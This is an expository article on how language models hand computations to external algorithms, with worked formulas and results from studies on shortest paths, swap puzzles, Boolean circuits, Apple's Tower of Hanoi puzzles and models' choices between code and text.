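# How reliably language models call external algorithms as problems grow

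## How a language model hands a problem to an external algorithm

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When a model multiplies two long numbers this way, each digit is a likely continuation of the digits before it, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the digit is correct. A three-line Python program, by contrast, squares a forty-digit number as exactly as a four-digit one.

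Developers connect language models to external algorithms, which are programs outside the model, such as an interpreter, a calculator or a search routine, that compute an exact result on request. The model requests a result by writing a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the program and supplies its inputs. Passing part of a problem to a program this way is called delegation, while working out the whole problem in the model's own text is called unaided reasoning.

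*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model produces a tool's name and a set of arguments that must fit the tool's specification. The surrounding software executes the call and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another call. The model samples the call token by token, like any other text, so the call can be malformed. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (Scotti, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a call that fails because the model never closed a parenthesis. Some vendors now force output into a required format, which prevents such syntax errors, but the numbers in the call can still be wrong.

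### A route between two towns

For example, a user might type in the lengths of seven roads between five towns and ask for the shortest route from Arden to Esk. The lengths in kilometres are Arden–Birch 4, Arden–Colne 2, Birch–Colne 1, Birch–Dale 5, Colne–Dale 8, Dale–Esk 3 and Birch–Esk 10.

The model first generates tokens that either open a tool call or begin a paragraph of reasoning. Suppose it opens a tool call and has two search routines available. Breadth-first search finds the route with the fewest roads, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the route with the smallest total length. The question is about length, so the model names Dijkstra's algorithm and writes out the start, the destination and all seven roads. The program then finds each town's shortest distance from Arden, starting with the nearest: Colne at 2, Birch at 3 (through Colne, which is shorter than the direct road), Dale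 at 8 and Esk at 11. It returns the route Arden–Colne–Birch–Dale–Esk and its length, 11, and the model puts both into a sentence for the user.

If the model names breadth-first search by mistake, the program returns Arden–Birch–Esk, which uses only two roads but is 14 km long. If the model names the right algorithm but leaves out the one-kilometre road between Birch and Colne, the program returns Arden–Birch–Dale–Esk at 12 km. That route exists and is 12 km long, and the program worked correctly, but on a map with a road missing. Both results are silent errors, meaning wrong results without an error message. Even after a perfect run, the model can still misreport the answer, for example by pairing 11 km with a route it had guessed earlier.

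Published descriptions divide the process into similar steps. *BiasBusters* (2025) lists task planning, tool selection, tool calling and response generation. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) describe a sequence that runs from the user's query to a chosen set of tools, a small program for each call, the output of each program, and a final answer based on all the outputs. They also study two failures that start outside the model, which occur when the query lacks something the tool needs ("What is the weather?", with no town) or when a tool is missing or not working.

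### Functions, code and formal descriptions

In the example, the model called a function that someone else had written and tested. The model only had to choose the function and supply its inputs. Choosing well takes some knowledge of how the available algorithms differ, and there can be many of them. *GDS Agent for Graph Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) offers the model fifteen path-finding tools, including Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman–Ford, A* and Yen's algorithm, which returns the k shortest routes instead of one and needs non-negative road lengths.

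A model can also write code and have an interpreter run it. On a shortest-path task in *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025), the model wrote a standard breadth-first search, the environment ran it, and the predictions had zero error at every path length tested. Code can express questions that a fixed menu of tools doesn't cover. But because the model writes the algorithm, the algorithm can be wrong, or correct but far too slow.

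The remaining option is a formal description for a solver, a general program that searches for values satisfying stated constraints. *CP-SynC* (2026) separates modelling, which expresses the requirements as constraints over variables, from solving, which searches for values that meet them. For the map, the description would have a yes-or-no variable for each road in each direction. The constraints would require the route to leave Arden and never return, end at Esk, and leave every other town as often as it enters it, and the objective would be to minimize total length. The description would not include a search procedure. MiniZinc is a widely used language for such descriptions, and a language model that writes them is called a formalizer.

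The ways a model can hand off a problem overlap. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares plain Python programs, Python programs that build constraints for a solver, and MiniZinc descriptions. The last two use the same solver, so they differ in the language the model must use to state the problem correctly.

Where the data is stored also matters, whichever form the call takes. In one set-up of *GraphTool-Instruction* (2024), the roads are already in a file, and the model first has to pass on the file's path. To do this, it copies one path instead of every road, whether there are seven roads or seven thousand.

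### Accuracy as a weighted average

Call one concrete problem, such as this map with these two towns, an instance, and let n be the size of the instances in an experiment. Accuracy is the share of all instances that the system answers correctly. Every instance falls into one of two groups, those on which the model called and those on which it did not, so

accuracy(n) = c(n) · t(n) + (1 − c(n)) · u(n)

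where c is the chance that the model calls, t the chance of a correct answer given a call, and u the chance of a correct answer unaided. Accuracy therefore always lies between t and u, and c sets how close it comes to either. With made-up numbers: if t is 0.95 and u is 0.20, a model that calls on 90% of instances scores 0.875, and one that calls on half of them scores 0.575. The algorithm is equally good in both cases.

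All three quantities can change with n. Unaided success usually falls as n grows. *GraphOmni* (2025) tested models that are now old. Four closed models working in text found shortest paths with 82% to 95% accuracy on graphs of 5 to 10 nodes, and 75% to 89% on graphs of 20 to 30. The calling rate depends on the available tool as well as the problem. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a hundred requests to review something. The model called the tool in 4% of cases when it wrote files and in every case when it submitted reviews.

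The t and u in the formula are success rates on the instances where the model itself chose to call the tool or not, so an experiment that forces or forbids calls measures something slightly different. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested each model without a tool, with an obligatory tool, and with a free choice. One task was to describe people and things with the help of web search, which is not an exact algorithm, but the same formula applies. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.61 without search and 0.76 with obligatory search. Given the choice, it searched 30% of the time. With the forced scores, the formula predicts 0.30 × 0.76 + 0.70 × 0.61 = 0.655, but the model scored 0.72. It probably searched more where searching helped, or answered without searching where it already knew the answer.

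The chance of success given a call breaks down further:

t = P(right algorithm) × P(faithful input, given the right algorithm) × P(finished run, given both) × P(correct use of the result, given all three)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the product does not assume that the steps fail independently. The product slightly underestimates the chance of a correct answer, because some mistakes are harmless. For example, if the model had dropped the eight-kilometre road from Colne to Dale, the answer would still have been 11 km.

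A system that calls an exact algorithm can therefore still give wrong answers. Exactness means that a finished run on the right input gives the right output. That adds a factor of one to the product and leaves the other factors unchanged. If each of the four steps succeeds 97% of the time, t is about 0.89. Wu and colleagues note that a calculator's output is unambiguous, but the model must still work out which computation the problem needs and write a valid expression for it. Llama3.2-3B, the smallest model they tested, called the calculator on 97% of a set of word problems with large numbers when free to choose whether to use it, but answered only 2% of them correctly.

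### What "problem size" measures

Papers on this subject plot accuracy against problem size, but they define size differently. Wu and colleagues test products of two to seven numbers and squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, vary the number of nodes in a graph from 10 to 10,000. Wang, Song and colleagues increase parameters such as the number of queens on a chessboard or customers on a delivery round. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, define size as depth, the smallest number of operations that turns a starting state into the target. They report that unaided accuracy falls below 50% at a depth between 19 and 31 operations.

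The length of the text is a poor stand-in for the rest of these, though it does matter, if only because a model can take in a limited number of tokens. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that a graph of 1,000 nodes takes about 9,100 tokens to write down if it is a tree, and about three million if every node connects to every other. Difficulty can also grow while length stays the same. On logic problems with fewer than 15 premises, *Certify What You Plant* (2026) found that accuracy fell from 58% for proofs of up to 7 steps to 17% for proofs of 13 or more. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) re-examined the results most often cited as evidence that accuracy falls steeply with length. They argue that accuracy in those experiments falls mainly with features of the task, such as the number of facts or the size of the graph of dependent steps, and not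 with raw token count.

The choice of variable matters even more for delegation, because different kinds of growth affect different terms of the formula. The set-ups suggest which terms growth should affect first.

| Experiment | What grows | Where the growth should bear first |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, squaring | digits in the number | unaided success; the call remains one short expression |
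| Guo and colleagues | operations needed | unaided success; the starting state need not take more text |
| Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, graph in the prompt | nodes | unaided success and faithful input |
| Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, graph in a file | nodes | finished run |
| Wang, Song and colleagues | parameters the program reads when it runs | right algorithm and finished run |

A finding that delegation stays reliable as problems grow may apply to numbers with more digits but not to graphs with more nodes. Even for graphs, it may apply only when the nodes are listed in a file rather than in the prompt.

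### Correct, wrong or no answer

Accuracy treats every failure alike, but a traveller who gets a 12 km route in place of the 11 km one is in a different position from one who gets a timeout. Each instance ends in one of three ways. The system returns a correct answer, it returns a wrong one, or it returns nothing usable because of a crash, a timeout or an abstention. As shares of all instances these are accuracy, the wrong-answer rate and the no-answer rate, and they sum to one. Fidelity is the share of returned answers that are correct:

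fidelity = accuracy / (accuracy + wrong-answer rate)

Accuracy and fidelity are both necessary measures because they can rank methods differently. Wang, Song and colleagues report that GPT-5.3-Codex, using plain Python, solved 63.4% of their 4,577 instances and returned wrong solutions on 14.7%, a fidelity of 81%. With MiniZinc, it solved only 52.2% but returned wrong solutions on just 4.3%, a fidelity of 92%. Which method is more reliable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

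Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues report both kinds of score under other names. Their "strict" score counts crashes, timeouts and oversized prompts as failures, so it measures accuracy. Their "lenient" score leaves those cases out, so it roughly measures fidelity. At 10,000 nodes with the graph in a file, they count 404 instances per model and record between 164 and 168 errors for ten of the fifteen models. However, their generator produced a graph of that size for only 118 of the 202 tasks. Each task has two descriptions, so 168 instances had no graph to load. The error counts and missing instances match about as closely at 100 and 1,000 nodes. Most of these errors are therefore probably due to missing graphs, although the main cause the researchers give is model-written programs overrunning a 60-second limit. Those programs may have been much more dependable at 10,000 nodes than the strict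 score implies.

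## What calling an algorithm fixes, and the errors it leaves

When a model works out a long computation in its own text, one mistake can make the answer wrong. Finding the shortest route between five towns takes a dozen or so additions and comparisons, which current models rarely get wrong, but with five hundred towns it can take thousands. Calling an external algorithm removes the mistakes in carrying out these steps, but the model can still make mistakes when it writes the call or copies the result.

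### Compounding error at a constant rate

Suppose a computation has m steps, and a model that has made no mistake so far makes one at the next step with probability e. The first step is correct with probability 1 − e, the first two are both correct with probability (1 − e)², and so on:

P(no error in m steps) = (1 − e)^m

With an error rate of e = 0.02 per step, the chance of an error-free run is 0.82 for 10 steps, 0.36 for 50 and 0.13 for 100. It drops below one half at the 35th step. A model would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step to complete 1,000 steps without an error nine times out of ten.

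*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply to Apple's study of puzzles, applies the same formula to tokens. If each token is right with probability 0.9999, an answer of 10,000 tokens is entirely correct less than 37% of the time. At 0.999, this falls below 0.005%. The comment gives this calculation to criticize it. The formula treats the first error as final, but a model may notice a mistake and go back, or see that the full answer is too long to write out and describe it some other way. The formula also assigns the same error rate to every token, although a closing bracket is much easier to get right than the next move in a puzzle.

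These objections show that the formula is too simple, but not that models recover from mistakes often enough to avoid what it predicts. Guo and colleagues studied mistakes in reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. The next step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one.

### An error rate that rises with depth

Guo and colleagues argue that the error rate is not constant either. In their main task, the model receives a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and must find a series of swaps between neighbouring items that puts the list into a target order. The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and ranges from 1 to 60. The grader applies the model's swaps to the starting list and accepts the answer only if the result matches the target exactly.

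They model the chance of an error at step i, given that all earlier steps were correct, as

e(i) = e₀ + g·i/L

Here e₀ is a base rate, g sets how quickly the model loses track of its earlier text, and L is the number of steps over which it can still use that text well. The chance of an error-free run is the product of 1 − e(i) over all m steps. Since 1 − x is never larger than exp(−x), the product is at most exp of minus the sum of the error rates. The base rate adds m·e₀ to that sum. The rising part adds g/L times 1 + 2 + … + m, which is g·m(m+1)/(2L). Therefore

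P(no error in m steps) ≤ exp(−m·e₀ − g·m(m+1)/(2L))

The argument doesn't need errors at different steps to be independent, because each e(i) already assumes a correct history.

For GPT-4o, the fit gives e₀ = 0.02 and g/L = 0.001, so the error rate rises from 2.1% at the first step to 5% at the thirtieth. The result is exp(−(0.2 + 0.055)) = 0.77 at depth 10, exp(−(0.44 + 0.253)) = 0.50 at depth 22, and exp(−(0.6 + 0.465)) = 0.34 at depth 30.

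| Depth (swaps) | Constant error rate of 2% | Rising error rate | GPT-4o, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 22 | 0.64 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The last two columns agree so well partly because the researchers chose e₀ and g/L to fit this very curve. The data determine only the ratio g/L, and the paper's separate values for g (0.15) and L (150) are assumptions. Comparing types of curve is more informative. A model with a constant error rate, also fitted to the data, explains 71% of the variation in accuracy, while the model with a rising rate explains 89%. A curve with one more parameter explains 92%, so the data favour a rising error rate but don't show that it follows this particular formula.

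The formula also bounds a different quantity from the one the grader measured. The formula concerns runs without any error, while the grader checked only whether the swaps led to the target. A model can misstate the list halfway through and still write the right swaps. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

Deeper puzzles also use longer lists, so each step involves more text. Other tasks separated the effect of step count from that of list length by adding steps while keeping the size of the state fixed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to one half at 21 steps when it simulated a simple state machine and at 23 when it traced a logic circuit. Both are close to the 22 steps for swaps, so longer lists are probably not the main cause of the decline.

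The proposed mechanism is less well supported than the curve. Language models find earlier information through attention, which assigns a weight to each token already in the text. Guo and colleagues think that these weights spread over more tokens as the trace grows, making the current state harder to pick out. In five open models, attention spread out with each step, and its spread had a correlation of around −0.7 with accuracy. But both change with depth, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The researchers estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in error that the fit requires.

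The Deterministic Horizon is the depth at which unaided accuracy crosses 50%. Among the twelve models tested, it ranges from 19 swaps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. Accuracy of 50% is low for exact work, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required accuracy rises. With the parameters for GPT-4o, the formula gives a 95% chance of an error-free run only up to a depth of about 2.4.

Several attempts to extend the horizon did little for puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps. Encouraging the models to reason for longer added about one percentage point, and telling them how many swaps the shortest solution had added between 3.6 and 6.9 points. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions added 0.9 points. Because the training result comes from one small model, it is weak evidence for the researchers' view that the limit is architectural.

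The horizons are dated, since the models tested range from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers ran o3 and o3-mini at medium effort. They also capped visible output at 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longest traces.

### Adding an exact solver

In another condition, Guo and colleagues gave the same models an exact solver for the swap puzzles and told them to use it. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, accuracy rose from 17–42% to 76–94%, depending on the model. GPT-4o's results by depth show where the solver helped most.

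| Depth (swaps) | Unaided | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| over 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

Calling the solver gave better results than unaided reasoning at every depth, even below the horizon. It removed only about half of the failures on the shortest puzzles, but about four fifths on puzzles longer than 50 swaps.

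The models still failed on between 6% and 24% of the deeper puzzles, with o3-mini failing least often and Qwen-2.5-7B most often. Guo and colleagues attribute these failures to formatting, parsing and transcription, all of which happen when text passes between the model and the program. The failures occurred even though the set-up made the call about as easy as it could be. There was only one tool, which nearly eliminated errors in choosing the algorithm. The prompt spelled out the call with the starting list and the target already filled in, so the model only had to reproduce it, and errors in the input were unlikely. A model that has to extract the lists from a user's description will probably do worse.

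Accuracy with the solver also fell with depth, from 94% to 82%, although the solver is exact at every depth. This may be partly because a deeper puzzle has a longer solution, which the model must copy into its answer. Copying errors at a rate of about 0.3% per swap would be enough to cause the whole decline. These errors would compound as they do in unaided reasoning, but the rate per swap would be a small fraction of the unaided rate. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked the model to verify and explain each step of the solver's solution. In doing so, the model may have tracked the list in text and perhaps changed a swap that was right.

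Guo and colleagues report only accuracy for this condition, so it is unclear how many failures were wrong answers and how many were missing answers. A malformed call usually produces an error message that software can catch, but a swap copied wrongly from a correct solution produces no message.

The researchers describe the gap between the two conditions as an upper limit on the benefit of delegation, because their solver never fails. They found similar gaps on tasks derived from software bugs, web navigation and database queries, where four models scored 21–44% unaided and 84–95% with a tool.

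### Boolean circuits and newer models

Newer models reason for longer and make fewer slips, so it is reasonable to ask whether they still fail at depth. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested some of them on a task where each step needs the same amount of new evidence but the calculation keeps growing. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.)

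In this task, a hidden rule turns a string of bits into a single output bit. The rule has many terms, each with its own switch and three of twelve data bits. A term fires when its switch is on and its three data bits are all 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms fire. The model receives the terms recovered so far, whose number is the depth, and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs. In these examples, the next term's switch is always on and all later switches are off. The model must name the next term's three data bits. There are 220 possible answers, so a guess succeeds about 0.45% of the time.

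Suppose two terms are known, one using bits 1, 2 and 3 and the other using bits 2, 4 and 5. In one example, both switches are on and the first six data bits are all 1 except bit 5. For simplicity, this illustration ignores the other six. The first known term fires and the second doesn't, so the known terms alone would give an output of 1. If the actual output is 0, the next term must have fired too, making the count even. Its three bits must therefore be among bits 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Repeating this for every example and keeping only the bits that survive each time soon narrows the answer to three.

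The last part of this procedure is equally easy at any depth, but working out which known terms fire takes longer as the terms accumulate. With 255 known terms and 32 examples, there are 8,160 term-example pairs to check, though about half are trivial because the switch is off. Shortcuts don't help because the positions in each term are random, so the earlier terms give no hint of the next one, and the examples look almost like noise if the earlier terms are ignored.

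Koplow and colleagues ran two frontier models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, at high reasoning effort, with and without a tool that executes code.

| Depth (known terms) | Sol 5.6, unaided | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, unaided | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

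Unaided, both models were close to guessing at depth 255. With code they were nearly always right, even though the data came as text in the prompt and the program needed all of it. The 44 of 46 leaves out four requests that ended in server errors. Counting all 50, Sol's accuracy was 88%, its wrong-answer rate 4% and its no-answer rate 8%, while its fidelity was 96%. With samples this small, a result of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of about 90%, so the experiment can't rule out a modest decline with depth like the one GPT-4o showed with the swap solver.

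The same paper covers four small Qwen3 models with 4 or 30 billion parameters. Two are "thinking" versions, which write a long reasoning trace first, and two are "instruct" versions, which don't. Without tools, all four performed near chance by depth 31. The researchers then let each model write code, run it and revise it up to ten times. The thinking models stayed accurate at large depths. The instruct models improved but still lost accuracy as depth grew. All four had the same interpreter, so this decline must come from the programs the instruct models wrote or the way they used the output. Koplow and colleagues state that the error rate with tools is essentially independent of depth for all four models, which is hard to reconcile with their curves for the instruct versions.

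Code might help even without being executed, because writing a program could lead a model to think more clearly and extra rounds give it more chances to correct itself. To test this, the researchers took cases in which a thinking model had just solved depth 31 with code. They left the working program and its output in the conversation, told the model it could no longer run code, and asked for the next term. The model could revise its answer three times. The 4-billion-parameter model got 0.2% right at first and none after its revisions. The larger one got 0.4% right throughout. These rates are no better than guessing, so having a correct program did not help these models unless something ran it.

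Running their programs also gave the models feedback. At depth 127, the smaller thinking model frequently wrote a faulty program first and repaired it after seeing the output, while the larger one often needed only one run.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* (2026), Galanti, one of the three researchers, describes an earlier version of the study and cautions that the task is deliberately narrow, with exactly checkable answers and a purely algebraic state. The collapse may be more or less common in tasks where the information to carry forward is messier.

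### Apple's puzzles and the rerun with tools

The argument over long computations became public in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, without tools. These models are now old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest.

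In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacked blocks.

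Accuracy collapsed at a different length in each puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi it collapsed at 7 or 8 disks, which need 127 or 255 moves. In Checker Jumping it collapsed at 4 checkers per colour, or 24 moves, and in River Crossing at 3 pairs, or 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about 4 in River Crossing. The error rate per step evidently depends on the puzzle as well as the model, so no single horizon applies to all exact computation. Errors didn't always follow a smooth curve within a puzzle either. With twelve disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50, earlier than with ten.

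Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution algorithm into the prompt, so the models only had to carry out its steps. Performance still collapsed at about the same problem size. Like the circuit experiment without execution, this suggests that the models had trouble following the procedure rather than finding it.

Critics replied that the models had reached their output limit. The Tower of Hanoi takes more than a thousand moves with ten disks, and a model may stop early rather than list them all. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first mistake came long before the limit, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the critics' objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer was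 not the only problem.

Another criticism was correct. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, and that the Apple study scored models as failing on such cases. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those sizes, but noted that the collapse began at three pairs, where a solution exists. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which requires almost 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three. A long solution can be easy to write down because, with four seats, one pair can ferry all the others across by repeating the same two moves.

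The Apple researchers withheld tools to measure reasoning. They also asked how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. A month later, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, let models write Python for the same puzzles and ran the code in an interpreter. They tested DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 and their reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, five times at each puzzle size. The table gives the number of successes out of five.

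| Puzzle and model | Unaided, sizes 3 / 5 / 7 / 9 / 11 / 13 | With Python, same sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 | 5 / 5 / 5 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 at every size |
| Tower of Hanoi, Qwen 3 | 5 / 1 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 at every size |
| Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 | 5 / 4 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 at every size |
| Blocks World, DeepSeek-V3 | 4 / 3 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 at every size |
| Checker Jumping, all four models | 0 at every size | 0 at every size |
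| River Crossing, DeepSeek-R1 | 1 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 4 at every size |

The Tower of Hanoi result answers the Apple researchers' question. Qwen 3 could rarely list the 31 moves for five disks, yet it wrote programs that produced a correct solution for thirteen disks, which takes at least 8,191 moves. This is an easy case because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, and the models had surely seen its solution many times. The interpreter was again essential, since no model solved nine or more disks when it wrote a program and then simulated it in text.

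With Python, the number of successes is the same at every size. Song and colleagues probably ran each program at all six sizes, in which case the six results are not independent tests. Still, the pattern shows that code changes how errors depend on size. An unaided model makes more mistakes as the puzzle grows, while a program that handles any size is either right at every size or wrong at every size. On Blocks World with three and five blocks, DeepSeek-V3 scored 4 and 3 out of 5 without code but only 1 out of 5 with it, because most of its programs were wrong. From seven blocks on, it scored 0 without code and 1 with it.

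The River Crossing scores are not credible as they stand. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but the puzzle has no solution with those boats for 7, 9, 11 or 13 pairs. Either their checker accepted invalid crossings or the boat was larger than they describe, and both also cast doubt on the score of 4 out of 5 on smaller puzzles.

Every model scored zero on Checker Jumping, with and without Python. With three checkers per colour, the board has only 140 possible arrangements, and a short search program can go through them all in an instant. The failures must therefore have come from the programs the models wrote, the format of their output or the way the experiment scored it. Song and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that models still cannot solve some reasoning problems, even with tools.

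## When models reason in text instead of using the algorithm

An exact algorithm can help only with the work a model passes to it. Sometimes a model doesn't call the algorithm and works through the whole problem in text. At other times it appears to delegate by writing a program, but it has already solved the problem in its reasoning trace and may just copy that answer into the program.

### The dip at medium sizes

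Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, studied when GPT-4o chose to write code. They gave it Code Interpreter, an OpenAI feature that lets a model write Python, run it and read the output, and asked it to multiply numbers of various lengths. GPT-4o correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large numbers in code. Its mistakes were on mid-sized numbers, which it often multiplied in text even though they were too long for that to be reliable. It scored 84% overall, but 100% when the prompt told it to answer in code.

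The accuracy formula c·t + (1 − c)·u shows how such a dip arises. Here c is the rate at which the model calls the algorithm, t is its success rate when it does, and u is its success rate when it doesn't. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Size of the numbers | c | t | u | Accuracy | Loss compared with always calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
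| medium | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| large | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

For the medium size, the calculation is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.69. Always calling would give an accuracy of t, so the loss in the last column is

t − accuracy = (1 − c) · (t − u)

The expected loss in accuracy from reasoning in text is the chance that the model leaves out the call, multiplied by the accuracy the call would have added. With small numbers nothing is lost, because the call wouldn't improve the answer. With large numbers little is lost, because the model almost never leaves out the call. The loss is greatest at medium sizes, where unaided reasoning is already unreliable but the model still often leaves out the call. A test that used only small and very large numbers would miss this loss.

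The calculation assumes that the model calls the algorithm on a random 40% of the medium instances. If it instead calls the algorithm only on instances it would get wrong unaided, it solves half of the instances in text and another 39% by calling, for an accuracy of 0.89. If it calls only on instances it could have solved unaided, accuracy is just 0.49. The calling rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a model delegates.

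The weaker models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 got every multiplication right because they switched to code as soon as the numbers became slightly longer. The larger model did worse, which Chen and colleagues call inverse scaling. In the formula, a weaker model has a lower u, but u hardly matters when c is close to 1.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's overconfidence. That is plausible, but the multiplication experiment measured how often the models wrote code, not how confident they were. In a separate set-up, the researchers asked each model to rate its chances of success with code and with text, then use the one it rated higher. GPT-4o scored 91% on multiplication this way, slightly better than with Code Interpreter. GPT-4o-mini scored 42%, compared with 100% with Code Interpreter and no rating.

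### Code that only restates text reasoning

Telling the model to write code every time worked for multiplication, where the program is a single line, but not for Game 24, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24.

With Code Interpreter, GPT-4o answered every Game 24 question in text and scored 18%. GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote code and scored 62%. GPT-3.5 also mostly wrote code and scored higher still, because it wrote a different kind of program. Given the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that tried the numbers in every order with different operators. GPT-4o-mini guessed (12 − 6) × 4 + 1 and wrote a program to evaluate that expression, which equals 25, not 24. One correct solution is 12 × (6 − 4) × 1. The interpreter did the arithmetic correctly, but the harder part is finding the right expression, and GPT-4o-mini did that in text.

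Instructions to use code often produced programs like GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o scored 5% on Game 24 when the prompt demanded a code answer and 23% when it demanded text. Adding a general-purpose prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, also led GPT-4o to write code most of the time, but it scored 88%. But GPT-4o-mini scored only 1% on multiplication with the same AutoGen prompt.

Across the study's 14 tasks, GPT-4o did about equally well whether it was told to use only code or only text. Some tasks needed programs that were hard for models of the time to write. In one robot-planning example, GPT-4o's program went into an infinite loop, while its text answer was at least partly right. On questions about dates, which take more common sense than computation, it scored 88% with text and 64% with code.

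Later work trained models to choose between code and text. *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to review GPT-4o's answers and direct it, over several rounds, to use one or the other. A script also scanned each program for loops, searches and similar features, to help the small model recognize programs too simple to be computing the answer. On 37 tasks, GPT-4o averaged 86.4 with this guidance and 70.5 with Code Interpreter. (These averages express each score as a percentage of the best score any method achieved on that task.) The score on Game 24 rose from 18% to 93%. Multiplication rose from 75% to 95%, but GPT-4o got 100% when it always wrote code, which shows that a fixed rule can do better than a trained model when the program is trivial.

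Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, trained the problem-solving model itself. Before this training, Qwen2.5-14B solved 44.1% of problems by reasoning in text and 44.4% when it could also run code. Training it to imitate successful solutions by GPT-4o raised its score to 60.1%, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded it mainly for correct answers, raised it to 72.4%. The 37 test tasks were not among the 107 it trained on, so what it learned about using code carried over to new tasks.

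Reinforcement learning on all 107 tasks together added only about 3 percentage points at first, while training on a single task added up to 27.4. The model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, because every attempt earns the same reward. The gain was larger when the researchers began with problems that the model solved about half the time.

### When newer models call

In 2026, Wu and colleagues let newer models decide when to use a calculator for their multiplication and squaring tasks.

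| Model | Products: called / correct | Squares: called / correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% / 100% | 97% / 99% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 11% / 29% | 56% / 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

GPT-OSS-120B skipped the call on many multiplication problems without losing accuracy. When a separate controller allowed it to call the algorithm on only 4% of them, it still got 91% right, so unaided it would have failed on roughly a tenth. When it chose for itself, it called the algorithm on nearly all of the problems it would have failed. Its score of 100% also rules out a dip in accuracy at medium sizes.

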